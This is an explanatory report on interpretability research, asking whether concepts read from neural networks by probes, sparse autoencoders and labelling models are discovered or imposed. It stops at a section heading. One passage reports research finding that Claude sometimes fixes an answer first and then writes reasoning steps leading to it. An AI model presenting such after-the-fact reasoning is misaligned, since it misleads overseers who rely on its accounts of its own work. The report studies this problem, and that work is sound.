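# Are the concepts found inside neural networks discovered or imposed?

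## How concepts are read from a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Researchers have therefore built tools that describe parts of a network in terms people already have, such as "legal text" or "the colour red". They disagree about how much of these descriptions comes from the network and how much from the people studying it.

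In the best-known example, published in May 2024 as *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied a tool called a sparse autoencoder to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest version of the tool sorted the model's internal activity into about 34 million units. Unit 31164353 responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, so the researchers named the unit after the bridge. When they held the unit at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In its public announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic wrote that it had found the concept of the bridge inside the model.

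A sceptical reader can accept all of this and still ask whether the model has that concept. The tool had to divide the activity into units that are mostly inactive, and people then had to name them, so perhaps the procedure was bound to report some such concept. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the related worry that the unit's name comes from the texts that activate it most, while most of the texts that activate it at all have nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues themselves observed that the unit responds more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions, and wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether their units capture the model's computation.

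### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. The list at any depth is therefore the starting list plus everything earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). An activation is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes an input. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space.

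A direction in that space gives each number in the list a fixed weight, such as 0.8 for the first, 0.6 for the second and 0 for the rest. An activation's score along the direction, or dot product, is the sum of its numbers multiplied by their weights. With these weights, an activation that begins 5, 10 scores 4 + 6 = 10. A single number in the list (loosely, a neuron) is the special case in which its own weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

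Why should directions mean anything? Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace much of the interest to an observation about older language models. Take the list for "king", subtract the list for "man", add the list for "woman", and the result lies close to the list for "queen". One fixed arrow seems to lead from male to female wherever it starts. The linear representation hypothesis generalises the observation. It holds that networks represent concepts as directions, so that the activation h for an input x is approximately a weighted sum:

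h(x) ≈ α₁(x)·φ₁ + α₂(x)·φ₂ + α₃(x)·φ₃ + …

Each φ is a direction, and each α(x) is the strength with which that direction is present for the input x.

The strong version of the hypothesis, which covers every concept a network uses, is open to counterexamples, such as days of the week that lie on a circle. The weak version covers only some concepts, so it is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that such a claim is testable only once it names the model, the layer, the concept and the set of inputs. "Claude represents the Golden Gate Bridge as a direction" does not meet that standard, because it leaves out the layer and the inputs.

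In this report, a concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an input, and a feature is a direction, or some other unit in the activations, that somebody has proposed as representing a concept. Usage in the field is looser, which matters because some definitions make every feature match a human concept automatically. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered one such definition, that features are properties humans understand, but rejected it because a network that predicts how proteins fold might depend on a chemical structure nobody has yet described. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that even under more careful definitions, explaining a network by its features assumes that parts of it represent things outside it.

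### More features than dimensions

Many single neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cats and cars. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. In one case, five features share two dimensions, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along a neighbouring direction gives about 0.31 when it should give 0. A later step can discard such small readings, but if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at strength 1, the false reading doubles to about 0.62. Superposition therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input.

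A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many features this allows in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If at most k features are active at once, each at strength 1 or less, and any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, the false readings add up to no more than ε. By this reasoning, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each with a single direction.

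The same paper distinguishes the direction a network adds to its activation for a concept from the direction that best detects that concept. The two can differ, though either might be called "the direction for cat", and a tool may report either one. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a network adds (1, 0) when a text is about a cat and (1, 1) when the text is happy. A happy text about a cat then produces (2, 1). The dot product of this activation with (1, 0), the direction added for cats, is 2, which is too high because happiness also contributed. The dot product with (1, −1) is 2 − 1 = 1, the correct value.

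Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in the case of large language models. If it is right, a model uses more directions than it has dimensions, so many different sets of directions can add up to the same activation. A tool needs some assumption beyond the activations themselves to choose among these sets.

### The instruments

The probe is the oldest of the common tools. Alain and Bengio proposed its linear form in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the example of a network that classifies the sentiment of a text. To test whether the network also represents parts of speech, a researcher collects words with labels such as "noun" and "verb", runs the words through the network and records the activations. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the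 label from the activation alone. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property learns one direction and a threshold. The researcher supplies the concept through the labels, and the probe tests only for that concept. High accuracy means that the information can be recovered from the activation. Belinkov stresses that the sentiment network may still not use this information, since the probe is trained without regard to how the network uses its activations.

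A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It is a second, small network that converts an activation into the strengths of a large dictionary of units, then rebuilds the activation from those strengths. Its training rewards an accurate copy and penalizes active units. In the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 units on average were active for any one token. Each active unit adds its own direction to the rebuilt activation, and this direction is the candidate feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast autoencoders with probes on the grounds that a concept is the input to a probe, whereas candidate concepts are the output of an autoencoder. Those candidates are only numbered units, so somebody still has to describe them in words.

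Neither tool shows that the network depends on what the tool finds. To test that, researchers intervene by changing a unit while the network is running and observing the output. To set a feature to a chosen value c, they add (c − α)·φ to the activation, where α is the feature's present strength, and then run the later layers on the result. They can also replace part of an activation with the corresponding part from a different input. If "Golden Gate Bridge" is the right name for the unit, raising it should push the answers towards the bridge, and it did. However, setting a feature to ten times its recorded maximum puts the network in a state that ordinary text does not produce, and its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that steers a behaviour, such as the one that makes a model refuse requests, need not be the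 only direction that does so, or a complete account of how the network represents that behaviour.

With millions of units, people cannot write all the names, so a language model writes most of them. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, the labelling model receives texts that activate a unit strongly and texts that activate it weakly, and must state what the strongly activating texts share. To score the label, a language model marks whether the stated concept is present in other texts, and the researchers compare those marks with the unit's actual values. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well a description fitted the activating text, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). This rating checks whether the concept is present when the unit is active. They found it harder to measure whether the unit is active whenever the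 concept is present. Both the labels and any concepts they identify are limited to what the labelling model can detect and describe.

Another kind of explanation is the chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. People can read it without special tools. The model produces the text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a later step can use a sum written down earlier. But each token also results from a full pass through all the layers, and the words are not guaranteed to describe the computation in those layers.

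### Penalties as priors

To train a probe or an autoencoder is to adjust its numbers until a score is as low as possible. The score commonly has two parts:

score = loss + λ × penalty

The loss measures how badly the tool fits the data, for example how many labels a probe gets wrong. The penalty, called a regularizer, increases with something the designer wants to avoid, such as large weights or many active units, regardless of how well the tool fits. The designer chooses a number, λ, that sets how much the penalty counts.

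Suppose the data require only that two units, a and b, satisfy 2a + b = 2. Infinitely many pairs fit perfectly. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute values, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is a = 1, b = 0. If the penalty is the sum of the squares, it is a = 0.8, b = 0.4. Two designers who choose different penalties can therefore report different numbers of active units from the same data, with the same quality of fit.

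A prior is an assumption that favours some descriptions before the data are seen, and a regularizer acts as one in a fairly exact sense. In Bayesian statistics, the plausibility of a description is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which the data term corresponds to the loss and the prior term to the weighted penalty. A penalty on squares corresponds to a bell-shaped prior, and a penalty on absolute values to one with a sharp peak at zero. Fixed restrictions have a similar effect, since a designer who allows only linear probes, or exactly 32 active units, has excluded the alternatives in advance.

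The resulting description may still be true. If a network uses only a few features at a time, a penalty on active units helps a tool find them. More data can also override a prior if the rival descriptions fit the data differently. If they fit equally well, the penalty determines which one the tool selects, however much data researchers collect.

### What it takes to say "airplane"

The designer's influence is easier to see in image networks. Feature visualization constructs an image that maximizes a chosen unit's activation. Without a regularizer, the image can be meaningless to people, so the method's developers added several kinds of regularizer to make the images look natural. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, warns that these choices may introduce artifacts.

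Räz, a philosopher of science, is mainly concerned with how researchers choose a word to describe a unit. His central example is a network that reportedly acquired the concept "airplane" while learning to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars. The method behind that report, network dissection, finds the region of each picture that most activates a neuron and compares it with regions that a separate program has labelled. The label that matches best becomes the neuron's name. But the program has a fixed list of labels, and the best one on the list may still be wrong. Philosophers of science know this problem from Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, which holds that choosing the best available hypothesis does not help if the true one is not among them.

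Even when people describe the regions in their own words instead of choosing from a list, a region of a picture can fit more than one description. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz connects this problem to W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of reference, the thesis that examples alone do not fix what a word refers to. As long as every plane in the sample is also a shiny tube, people cannot tell from the examples which one the network responds to. Saying that the network learned "airplane" therefore requires human interpretation.

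Räz thinks networks can have concepts. He sets a low bar for having one, requiring neither consciousness nor mental states, and he takes the evidence to show that networks learn real relations between concepts. To check the concepts that researchers report, he proposes asking whether several independent methods find the same concept, and testing the methods on artificial data whose intermediate parts carry known labels. Such a dataset could start with pictures of shiny tubes that are not aircraft. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they all take their concept names from the same list or the same people.

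The problem also arises with language models. Researchers at Anthropic draw diagrams of how features influence one another as a model produces an answer, and they group features by hand into larger, named units to make the diagrams readable. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) calls this work "ontological scaffolding", arguing that the diagrams make no sense until people have decided which concepts the features stand for.

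### Where a vocabulary can enter

An explanation's vocabulary is the set of concepts it may use. The most obvious source of a vocabulary is the tool used to read the network, where it can come from a probe's labels, an autoencoder's penalty or the words of a labelling model. A badly chosen vocabulary gives a poor account of the network's computation but doesn't change that computation.

Developers can also introduce a vocabulary of concepts when they train the model. They may add a penalty that favours simpler units, or make the network base its predictions on units that stand for listed concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model. Such training changes the computation, so the network may start using a concept it didn't use before. If it does, the fact that people supplied the concept no longer counts against the explanation.

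The last place to read concepts is the text a model writes about its own reasoning. This text is already in human language, because the model learned from human writing and developers may reward reasoning that people can follow. The words may influence the model's later computation, or they may accompany a computation that depends on something else, and the text can look the same in both cases.

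## What it would mean to impose a concept

The charge that researchers impose their concepts on a network means different things depending on where their vocabulary enters. This section calls the three cases selection, formation and display.

### Selection, formation and display

In selection, the tool's prior determines which concepts researchers report, and the model itself is unchanged. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq give a small example in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. A network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A researcher trains a sparse autoencoder with four units on these activations. Each object would activate two units if they stood for "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", but only one if they stood for combinations such as "blue square". Because training penalises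 active units, the autoencoder learns the combinations, although no later layer uses them. The name "blue square" still fits its unit perfectly, since the unit is active only for blue squares.

In formation, training pressure makes the model compute with the supplied concepts. One example is the concept bottleneck, a layer of named units that designers put between the input and the output. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes training such a network on two losses at once. One loss penalizes wrong outputs. The other penalizes any named unit that disagrees with human labels, such as a "sports" unit that stays low on a text about football. Since the output depends on these units, a network that learns the task this way uses "sports" in its computation. The concept is then both imposed and real, just as a pupil who has learned to add in base ten really uses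 base ten, though somebody else chose it. Guide Labs, which builds such models, applied the pressure from the start of training its own model, Steerling-8B, on the grounds that later training has to rearrange what the network has already formed.

In display, the model shows the supplied concepts while its computation depends on something else. According to one reader's summary of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about research on Claude, in one case Claude settles on the number that a calculation should reach and then works out steps that lead there. Someone who sees only the steps would take the number to be their result. Anthropic asked more generally whether Claude's written reasoning gives the steps it took or is sometimes "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

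These cases call for different evidence. To detect selection, a researcher has to examine how later layers use the activations, as well as the activations themselves, and can also retrain the tool with a different prior to see which concepts it still finds. To detect formation, a researcher has to compare a model trained under the pressure with a similar one trained without it, and test whether the output depends on the new units.

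*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why reading more of a model's text cannot show whether its explanation of an answer used a particular feature. The model writes the explanation in a further pass through the network, after it has produced the answer. Suppose researchers change a feature that they know affects the answer, and the explanation never mentions it. The computation that wrote the explanation may have had no contact with that feature, or it may have used the feature without naming it. The text is the same in both cases, so the researchers have to examine the activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites earlier work in which models' explanations systematically failed to describe what determined their decisions.

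### The sceptical argument

The strongest general case against concepts found in finished networks is an argument about selection. It runs as follows:

1. Many different decompositions fit the same activations equally well.
2. The activations therefore cannot choose among them, so the tool's prior does.
3. Researchers chose that prior because it gives results that people can read.
4. So the concepts that the tool reports belong to the prior, and the model need not have them.

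The claim about many decompositions is easy to prove in the simplest case. Write a network's activation as h = Dz, where the columns of the matrix D are the dictionary's directions and z is the list of their strengths. Let R be any invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, R⁻¹, exactly undoes what R does. Multiplying by R and then by R⁻¹ changes nothing, so both can go in the middle:

h = Dz = D(RR⁻¹)z = (DR)(R⁻¹z)

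DR is a new dictionary and R⁻¹z is a new list of strengths. Together they give exactly the same activation for every input, and there are infinitely many choices of R.

In two dimensions, let the original directions be (1, 0) for "legal text" and (0, 1) for "French". Rotating both by about 37 degrees gives the new directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), neither of which has an obvious name. An English contract produces the activation (5, 0). In the original dictionary its strengths are 5 and 0. In the rotated one they are 4 and −3, because

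4·(0.8, 0.6) − 3·(−0.6, 0.8) = (3.2 + 1.8, 2.4 − 2.4) = (5, 0)

Both descriptions fit the activations exactly. Collecting more texts would not help us choose between them, since the same algebra applies to each new activation. Many autoencoders are built to use only non-negative strengths, which would exclude the rotated description, but that constraint comes from the autoencoder's design rather than from the activations.

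A dictionary with more directions than dimensions allows still more ways to describe the same activation. If (1, 1) joins the original pair, the activation (1, 1) can come from the new direction alone or from the two old ones together. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this ambiguity can remain even when the dictionary is fixed. For some dictionaries, any encoder (the part of an autoencoder that assigns the strengths) can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations just as accurately but activates different units on some inputs.

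### The theorem on disentanglement

A more general result comes from research on disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each unit follows one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's size, colour or position. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unsupervised disentanglement, which uses no labels, is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data.

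Their theorem begins with two or more independent factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d), whose joint probability density is the product of their separate densities. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere. In words, a small change to any one of the original factors changes every one of the new ones.

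For example, rotating a round, bell-shaped cloud of points by 37 degrees leaves it looking the same, although each new axis mixes both of the old ones. The theorem also covers distributions that this rotation would change, such as points spread evenly over a square, but for those f must be more complicated than a rotation.

Suppose that a method has found the factors z perfectly. Another process could have produced the same data from the factors f(z), and the method's answer is completely entangled with respect to that process. Since the method uses only the data, it cannot determine which process is the true one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later summary of this work, notes that even infinite data would not help.

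They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They did not conclude that the task is hopeless, because the theorem is about arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that a suitable assumption can exploit. But the assumption has to match the data, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

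### How much the prior decides

The sceptic is right that a prior has to choose, but the prior only favours having few active directions, and the activations determine which directions those are. For the English contract, the original dictionary has one active unit, with a strength of 5, and the rotated dictionary has two, whose absolute strengths add up to 7. A penalty on absolute values therefore favours the original. (A penalty on squares is the same for both, because 5² = 4² + 3².) In a different network, whose activations often fall on (4, 3), the original dictionary needs strengths of 4 and 3 while the rotated one needs only 5 and 0, so the same penalty on absolute values favours the rotated dictionary.

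A sparse description is unique under some conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives one based on a dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that can be combined, with nonzero weights, to add up to zero. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different descriptions with at most m active units each, because subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a spark of 3, so descriptions with one active unit are unique and descriptions with two are not. Computing the spark is infeasible for large dictionaries, and the condition takes the dictionary as given. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that an accurate reconstruction does not by itself identify the directions that produced the activations.

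Researchers chose the prior partly because people can read the results. Sparsity also has a justification unrelated to readability, since superposition depends on it. But Nelson and colleagues observe that most work in the area judges whether an autoencoder has found the right units by comparing them with concepts people understand. That comparison would not have helped with the coloured shapes, where "blue" and "blue square" are equally readable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, criticises the choice among equally good explanations for resting on "arbitrary inductive biases that are rarely validated".

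A motive for finding a result is not evidence against it, though. Tracking many of the distinctions that people draw helps a network predict human writing, because those distinctions affect which word comes next. Some overlap between readable concepts and the network's own variables is therefore likely, but this doesn't show that any particular unit matches a readable concept.

### Where the conclusion can fail

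The sceptic's conclusion fails if the prior is true of the model. Nelson and colleagues work out the conditions this requires for sparse autoencoders. The reconstruction error must be low, directions that occur together must be close to perpendicular, and the combinations of active units must vary enough that, for example, no two units always appear together. Under these conditions, two autoencoders trained separately on the same kind of data will find nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from the order and sign of the units.

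Nelson and colleagues first tested this on artificial data built from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, so the sparse description was true by construction. They matched up the directions from each pair of training runs and measured their similarity, where 1 means identical. A standard autoencoder scored 0.61, and the best of their modified versions scored 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same two designs scored 0.81 and 0.80. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to difficulties in training the autoencoder. Real activations may also fit the sparse description less well than data made to fit it, and these scores don't show how much each explanation contributes. Even high agreement would not show that a concept was discovered, since two runs can agree on an imposed concept such as "blue square".

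Intervening on a network gives information that its activations alone don't. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of ten neurons that helps a network compute x². Each neuron outputs a straight-line function of x, cut off at zero, and the next step adds the ten outputs with fixed weights to approximate the square. The space of activations has ten dimensions, but the result depends on only one direction in it, given by those weights. An autoencoder trained on the activations would return several directions, probably not including this one. A researcher who shifts the activations along any of the nine perpendicular directions will see no change in the result, and can reject the claim that the network uses that direction to compute x². Shifting them along the direction of the weights does change the result.

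That test is easy only because the example has one output. In a larger version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions at once, and the directions used for one function overlap with those used for others. Interventions also have limits, for instance when a network has a second route to the same result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends restricting which descriptions researchers accept when many fit the same recordings, and using more targeted interventions when several mechanisms in the network could each produce the behaviour alone.

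The argument gives good reason to distrust a concept supported only by the fact that a tool found it and people could name it, but no reason to reject one whose predicted effects researchers have checked in the model.

### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

Naming a unit in an explanation involves a claim about what the unit does and a claim about what it means. Guide Labs distinguishes these as causal and semantic faithfulness, and divides them into five conditions. The conditions apply to a model that gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, which is the sum of contributions from named concepts and a remainder. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the token "striker" has a logit of 3.0, with 2.0 from "sports", 0.5 from "newspapers" and 0.5 from the remainder.

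Causal faithfulness covers three of the conditions. Nativeness requires the units to be part of the computation that produces the output. Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of a change in advance. For example, if it predicts that removing "sports" will lower the logit by 2.0, the observed drop must fall within a stated tolerance of that number. Validity requires that training prepared the model for changes of this kind. Setting Claude's Golden Gate Bridge unit to ten times its recorded maximum would fail this condition.

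The other two conditions, interpretation and coverage, make up semantic faithfulness. Interpretation requires the description people read to match what the unit carries. Coverage requires the named concepts to account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the remainder to be reported. In the example, the named concepts account for 2.5 out of 3.0, or about 83 per cent.

An explanation can meet all the causal conditions and still mislead. Guide Labs gives the example of a unit named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Removing the unit changes the output by exactly the predicted amount, because the prediction is based on the unit's actual contribution, not its name. But a reader who sees "sports" in the explanation of a hiring decision would not learn that gender had influenced it. This extra information is called leakage. Because of it, formation can make a unit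 affect the model's output without limiting the unit to the concept in its label.

Guide Labs holds that tools applied to a finished model fail these conditions. It says autoencoders violate agreement because a unit can help rebuild an activation without having any causal role. This is a fair reason not to assume a causal role, but some units may still have one, and researchers can test a particular unit after training. A written chain of reasoning can also violate agreement, as it does under display, where changing a reason the model gave doesn't change its answer.

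### The network that draws giraffes

Bushnaq also proposed a thought experiment in which a readable, well-behaved unit is still the wrong one. A user types "draw me a giraffe" and a network draws it. The first thirty layers work out what the user wants and summarise it in fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers with purely geometric procedures, none of which depends on whether the animal is a giraffe.

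A researcher now trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from the second half, using requests for many different animals. Almost every drawing involves most of the fifty numbers, so describing it by shape takes many active units, while describing it by species takes one. Bushnaq expects the autoencoder to learn units for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger dictionary to add ones such as "fat giraffe". The researcher might conclude that the network has packed representations of a huge number of animals into a small space.

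Steering might not expose the mistake. The "giraffe" direction is a combination of shape settings, so adding it to the activation would make the drawing more like a giraffe, much as raising the bridge unit pushed Claude towards the bridge. A better test is to set the fifty numbers to values that suit a unicorn. The network then draws a unicorn, even if its training data contained none and its first thirty layers could never have produced those settings. We would have reason to expect this if we understood the numbers in terms of shape, but not if we had only a catalogue of known animals.

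One reader replied that autoencoders are better suited to language models than to this network. The drawing network performs the same task on every input. A language model can perform a huge number of tasks but does roughly one at a time, so there is real sparsity for the autoencoder to find. The autoencoder also has to share a limited dictionary among all the tasks. It may do better to use fifty units for shapes, even though the shapes are active together, than a thousand units for animals. On this view, the danger grows with the size of the dictionary relative to the number of tasks.

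Bushnaq later described a harder case, in which a language model uses concepts for both animals and their attributes. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others respond to furriness, perhaps to infer that somebody with allergies will have trouble. The model places a thousand animal directions in a space spanned by fifty attributes. Its activation equals the weighted sum of the animals present and also the weighted sum of their attributes, so adding the two sums gives twice the activation. No single dictionary can therefore have strengths that match all the quantities the circuits read. A circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand small connections if the researcher describes the activation by animals, and a circuit that stores a fact about elephants appears to have fifty if the researcher describes it by attributes. The model's computation depends on both sets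 of distinctions, so both belong to its ontology. An autoencoder that found only the animals would miss attributes such as furriness, even if it identified every animal correctly.

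## What sparse autoencoders assume

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a list z of strengths, one for each unit:

z = σ(W·x + b₁)

Each row of the matrix W is one unit's encoder direction. The unit takes the dot product of the activation with this direction and adds a constant from the list b₁. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero. In the earliest designs for language models, σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The decoder rebuilds the activation:

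x̂ = D·z + b₂

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, or atoms, and b₂ is a second list of constants. For one activation, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second contains the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute strengths of all m units. Designers really want to keep L0, the number of active units, low. But L0 changes in whole steps, which gives training no slope to follow, so they use L1 instead. Doubling every atom and halving every strength would halve the L1 penalty without changing the copy. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of every atom at 1, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

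### From the penalty to a prior

The L1 penalty follows from a specific guess about how activations arise. Suppose that an activation is D·z plus bell-shaped noise with variance v (leaving out the constants), and that each strength comes independently from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−q|z|) and peaks sharply at zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a list of strengths, given the activation, is

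p(z | x) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2v) · exp(−q(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|))

Maximum a posteriori estimation chooses the z that makes this probability as large as possible. That is the same as making its negative logarithm as small as possible. Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by 2v gives

‖x − Dz‖² + 2vq·(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

which is the autoencoder's loss with λ = 2vq. Because the ReLU rules out negative strengths, only the right half of the Laplace distribution applies.

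The guess treats the units as independent, so an active "king" unit makes an active "throne" unit no more likely. It also treats low strengths as more probable than high ones, which biases the result downward. For a single unit whose correct strength is a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 1, a correct strength of 5 becomes 4.5, and one of 0.4 becomes zero.

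Two later designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest results and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU gives each unit a learned threshold and passes any result above it unchanged. It penalizes L0 directly, using an approximation for the missing slope. If three units compute 3, 2 and −1, the ReLU returns (3, 2, 0), while TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 2.5 both return (3, 0, 0).

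*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives the priors behind these designs. TopK assumes that every activation contains exactly k active units, whether the token is a comma or the last word of a long legal argument. It treats every set of k units as equally likely, and likewise every strength up to some maximum. JumpReLU lets the number of active units vary and penalizes each one equally, whatever its strength. For a given number of active units, it also treats all sets as equally likely. Both designs therefore drop the assumption about strengths but keep the assumption that no concepts are more likely than others to occur together.

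### The cost of a red square

Chughtai and Bushnaq's coloured shapes can be used to calculate which dictionary the penalty favours. Suppose the model has four directions of length 1, all at right angles, for red, blue, square and circle. Its activation for a red square is r + s, the sum of the directions for red and square. One possible dictionary has an atom for each colour and each shape, and another has an atom for each combination. By Pythagoras, r + s has length √2. Atoms must have length 1, so the "red square" atom is (r + s)/√2, and its strength is √2.

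| Dictionary | Atoms | Strengths for a red square | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | red, blue, square, circle | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Compound | red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | √2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The dictionary of compounds and the dictionary of separate colours and shapes each have four atoms and rebuild all four objects exactly, so the sparsity penalty determines which has the lower loss. Both L0 and L1 are lower for the compounds. TopK with k = 1 can rebuild the objects only with compounds, while with k = 2 both dictionaries give the same loss. The loss does not depend on how the model uses the activation, so it favours "red square" even if later layers read colour and shape separately.

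In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a tiny network with this two-by-two structure. The autoencoders learned the combinations for almost every setting of λ and the learning rate, sometimes even when three quarters of the examples contained only one feature.

The two-by-two case is unusually favourable to compounds because it has as many combinations as separate properties, four of each. With n colours and n shapes, a dictionary needs 2n atoms to represent the properties separately or n² to represent the combinations, so a hundred of each would take 200 or 10,000. Anders and colleagues expect the separate features to return as n grows. But dictionaries have also grown, to millions of units in the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, and a large dictionary has room for many combinations.

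Variation in strength can also count against the compounds. An activation of 2r + s, for a vivid red and a faint square, is not a multiple of r + s, and no mixture of the four compounds with non-negative strengths produces it. This may no longer hold when there are too few dimensions. Anders and colleagues' network squeezes its four features into two dimensions, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. The point (2, 1) then has an L1 penalty of 3 along the axes but only about 2.83 along the diagonals, which are the compound directions, so the autoencoders kept the compounds when the strengths varied. A defender could fairly reply that the diagonals describe this two-dimensional data well, and that "true feature" here means only what the experimenters had in mind.

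### Splitting and absorption

The same arithmetic applies when one concept contains another. Leask and colleagues cite a case where a small dictionary had one unit for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters in base64, one for digits in base64 and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It does little harm if the narrower units together cover the broad concept, because a researcher can then combine them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two units in an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens that start with a capital "L".

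Feature absorption is harder to notice. The word "short" starts with S, so its activation contains a direction for "starts with S" as well as one for the word itself. Using two separate units would give an L1 penalty of 2, as with the red square. If the "short" unit's atom includes both directions, the "starts with S" unit can stay off and the penalty falls to √2. The "starts with S" unit still has to respond to "snake", so it ends up responding to words that start with S, except those that another unit has absorbed.

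Chanin and colleagues showed that the overlap between the concepts causes this. They placed four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. The first occurred in 25 per cent of examples, and the other three in 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered all four perfectly, so the prior worked where it fitted the data. They then made the second feature occur only when the first did, but just as often as before. The first unit then switched off whenever the second feature occurred, and the second unit's atom pointed along the sum of both features.

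In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found a unit that seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means that a unit activates on every instance of a concept and on nothing else. The unit didn't activate on "short", but a unit for that word did. The "short" unit's atom was only about a fifth as aligned with S as the first unit's, but the unit activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of S. Switching off the "short" unit had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S component from the unit's atom.

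The model still had and used the information that "short" starts with S, and a simple linear probe could read it, so we can attribute the gap in the "starts with S" unit to the autoencoder rather than the model. The gap is a case of selection. Both labels also fail semantically, because the "starts with S" unit misses a word that starts with S, and the "short" unit carries first-letter information that its label omits.

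Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active units. Their measure probably understates it, because it counts only cases in which the main unit does not activate at all and a single other unit dominates. A researcher who relies on one unit to detect deception may therefore miss some kinds of deception.

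### Looking for the basic units

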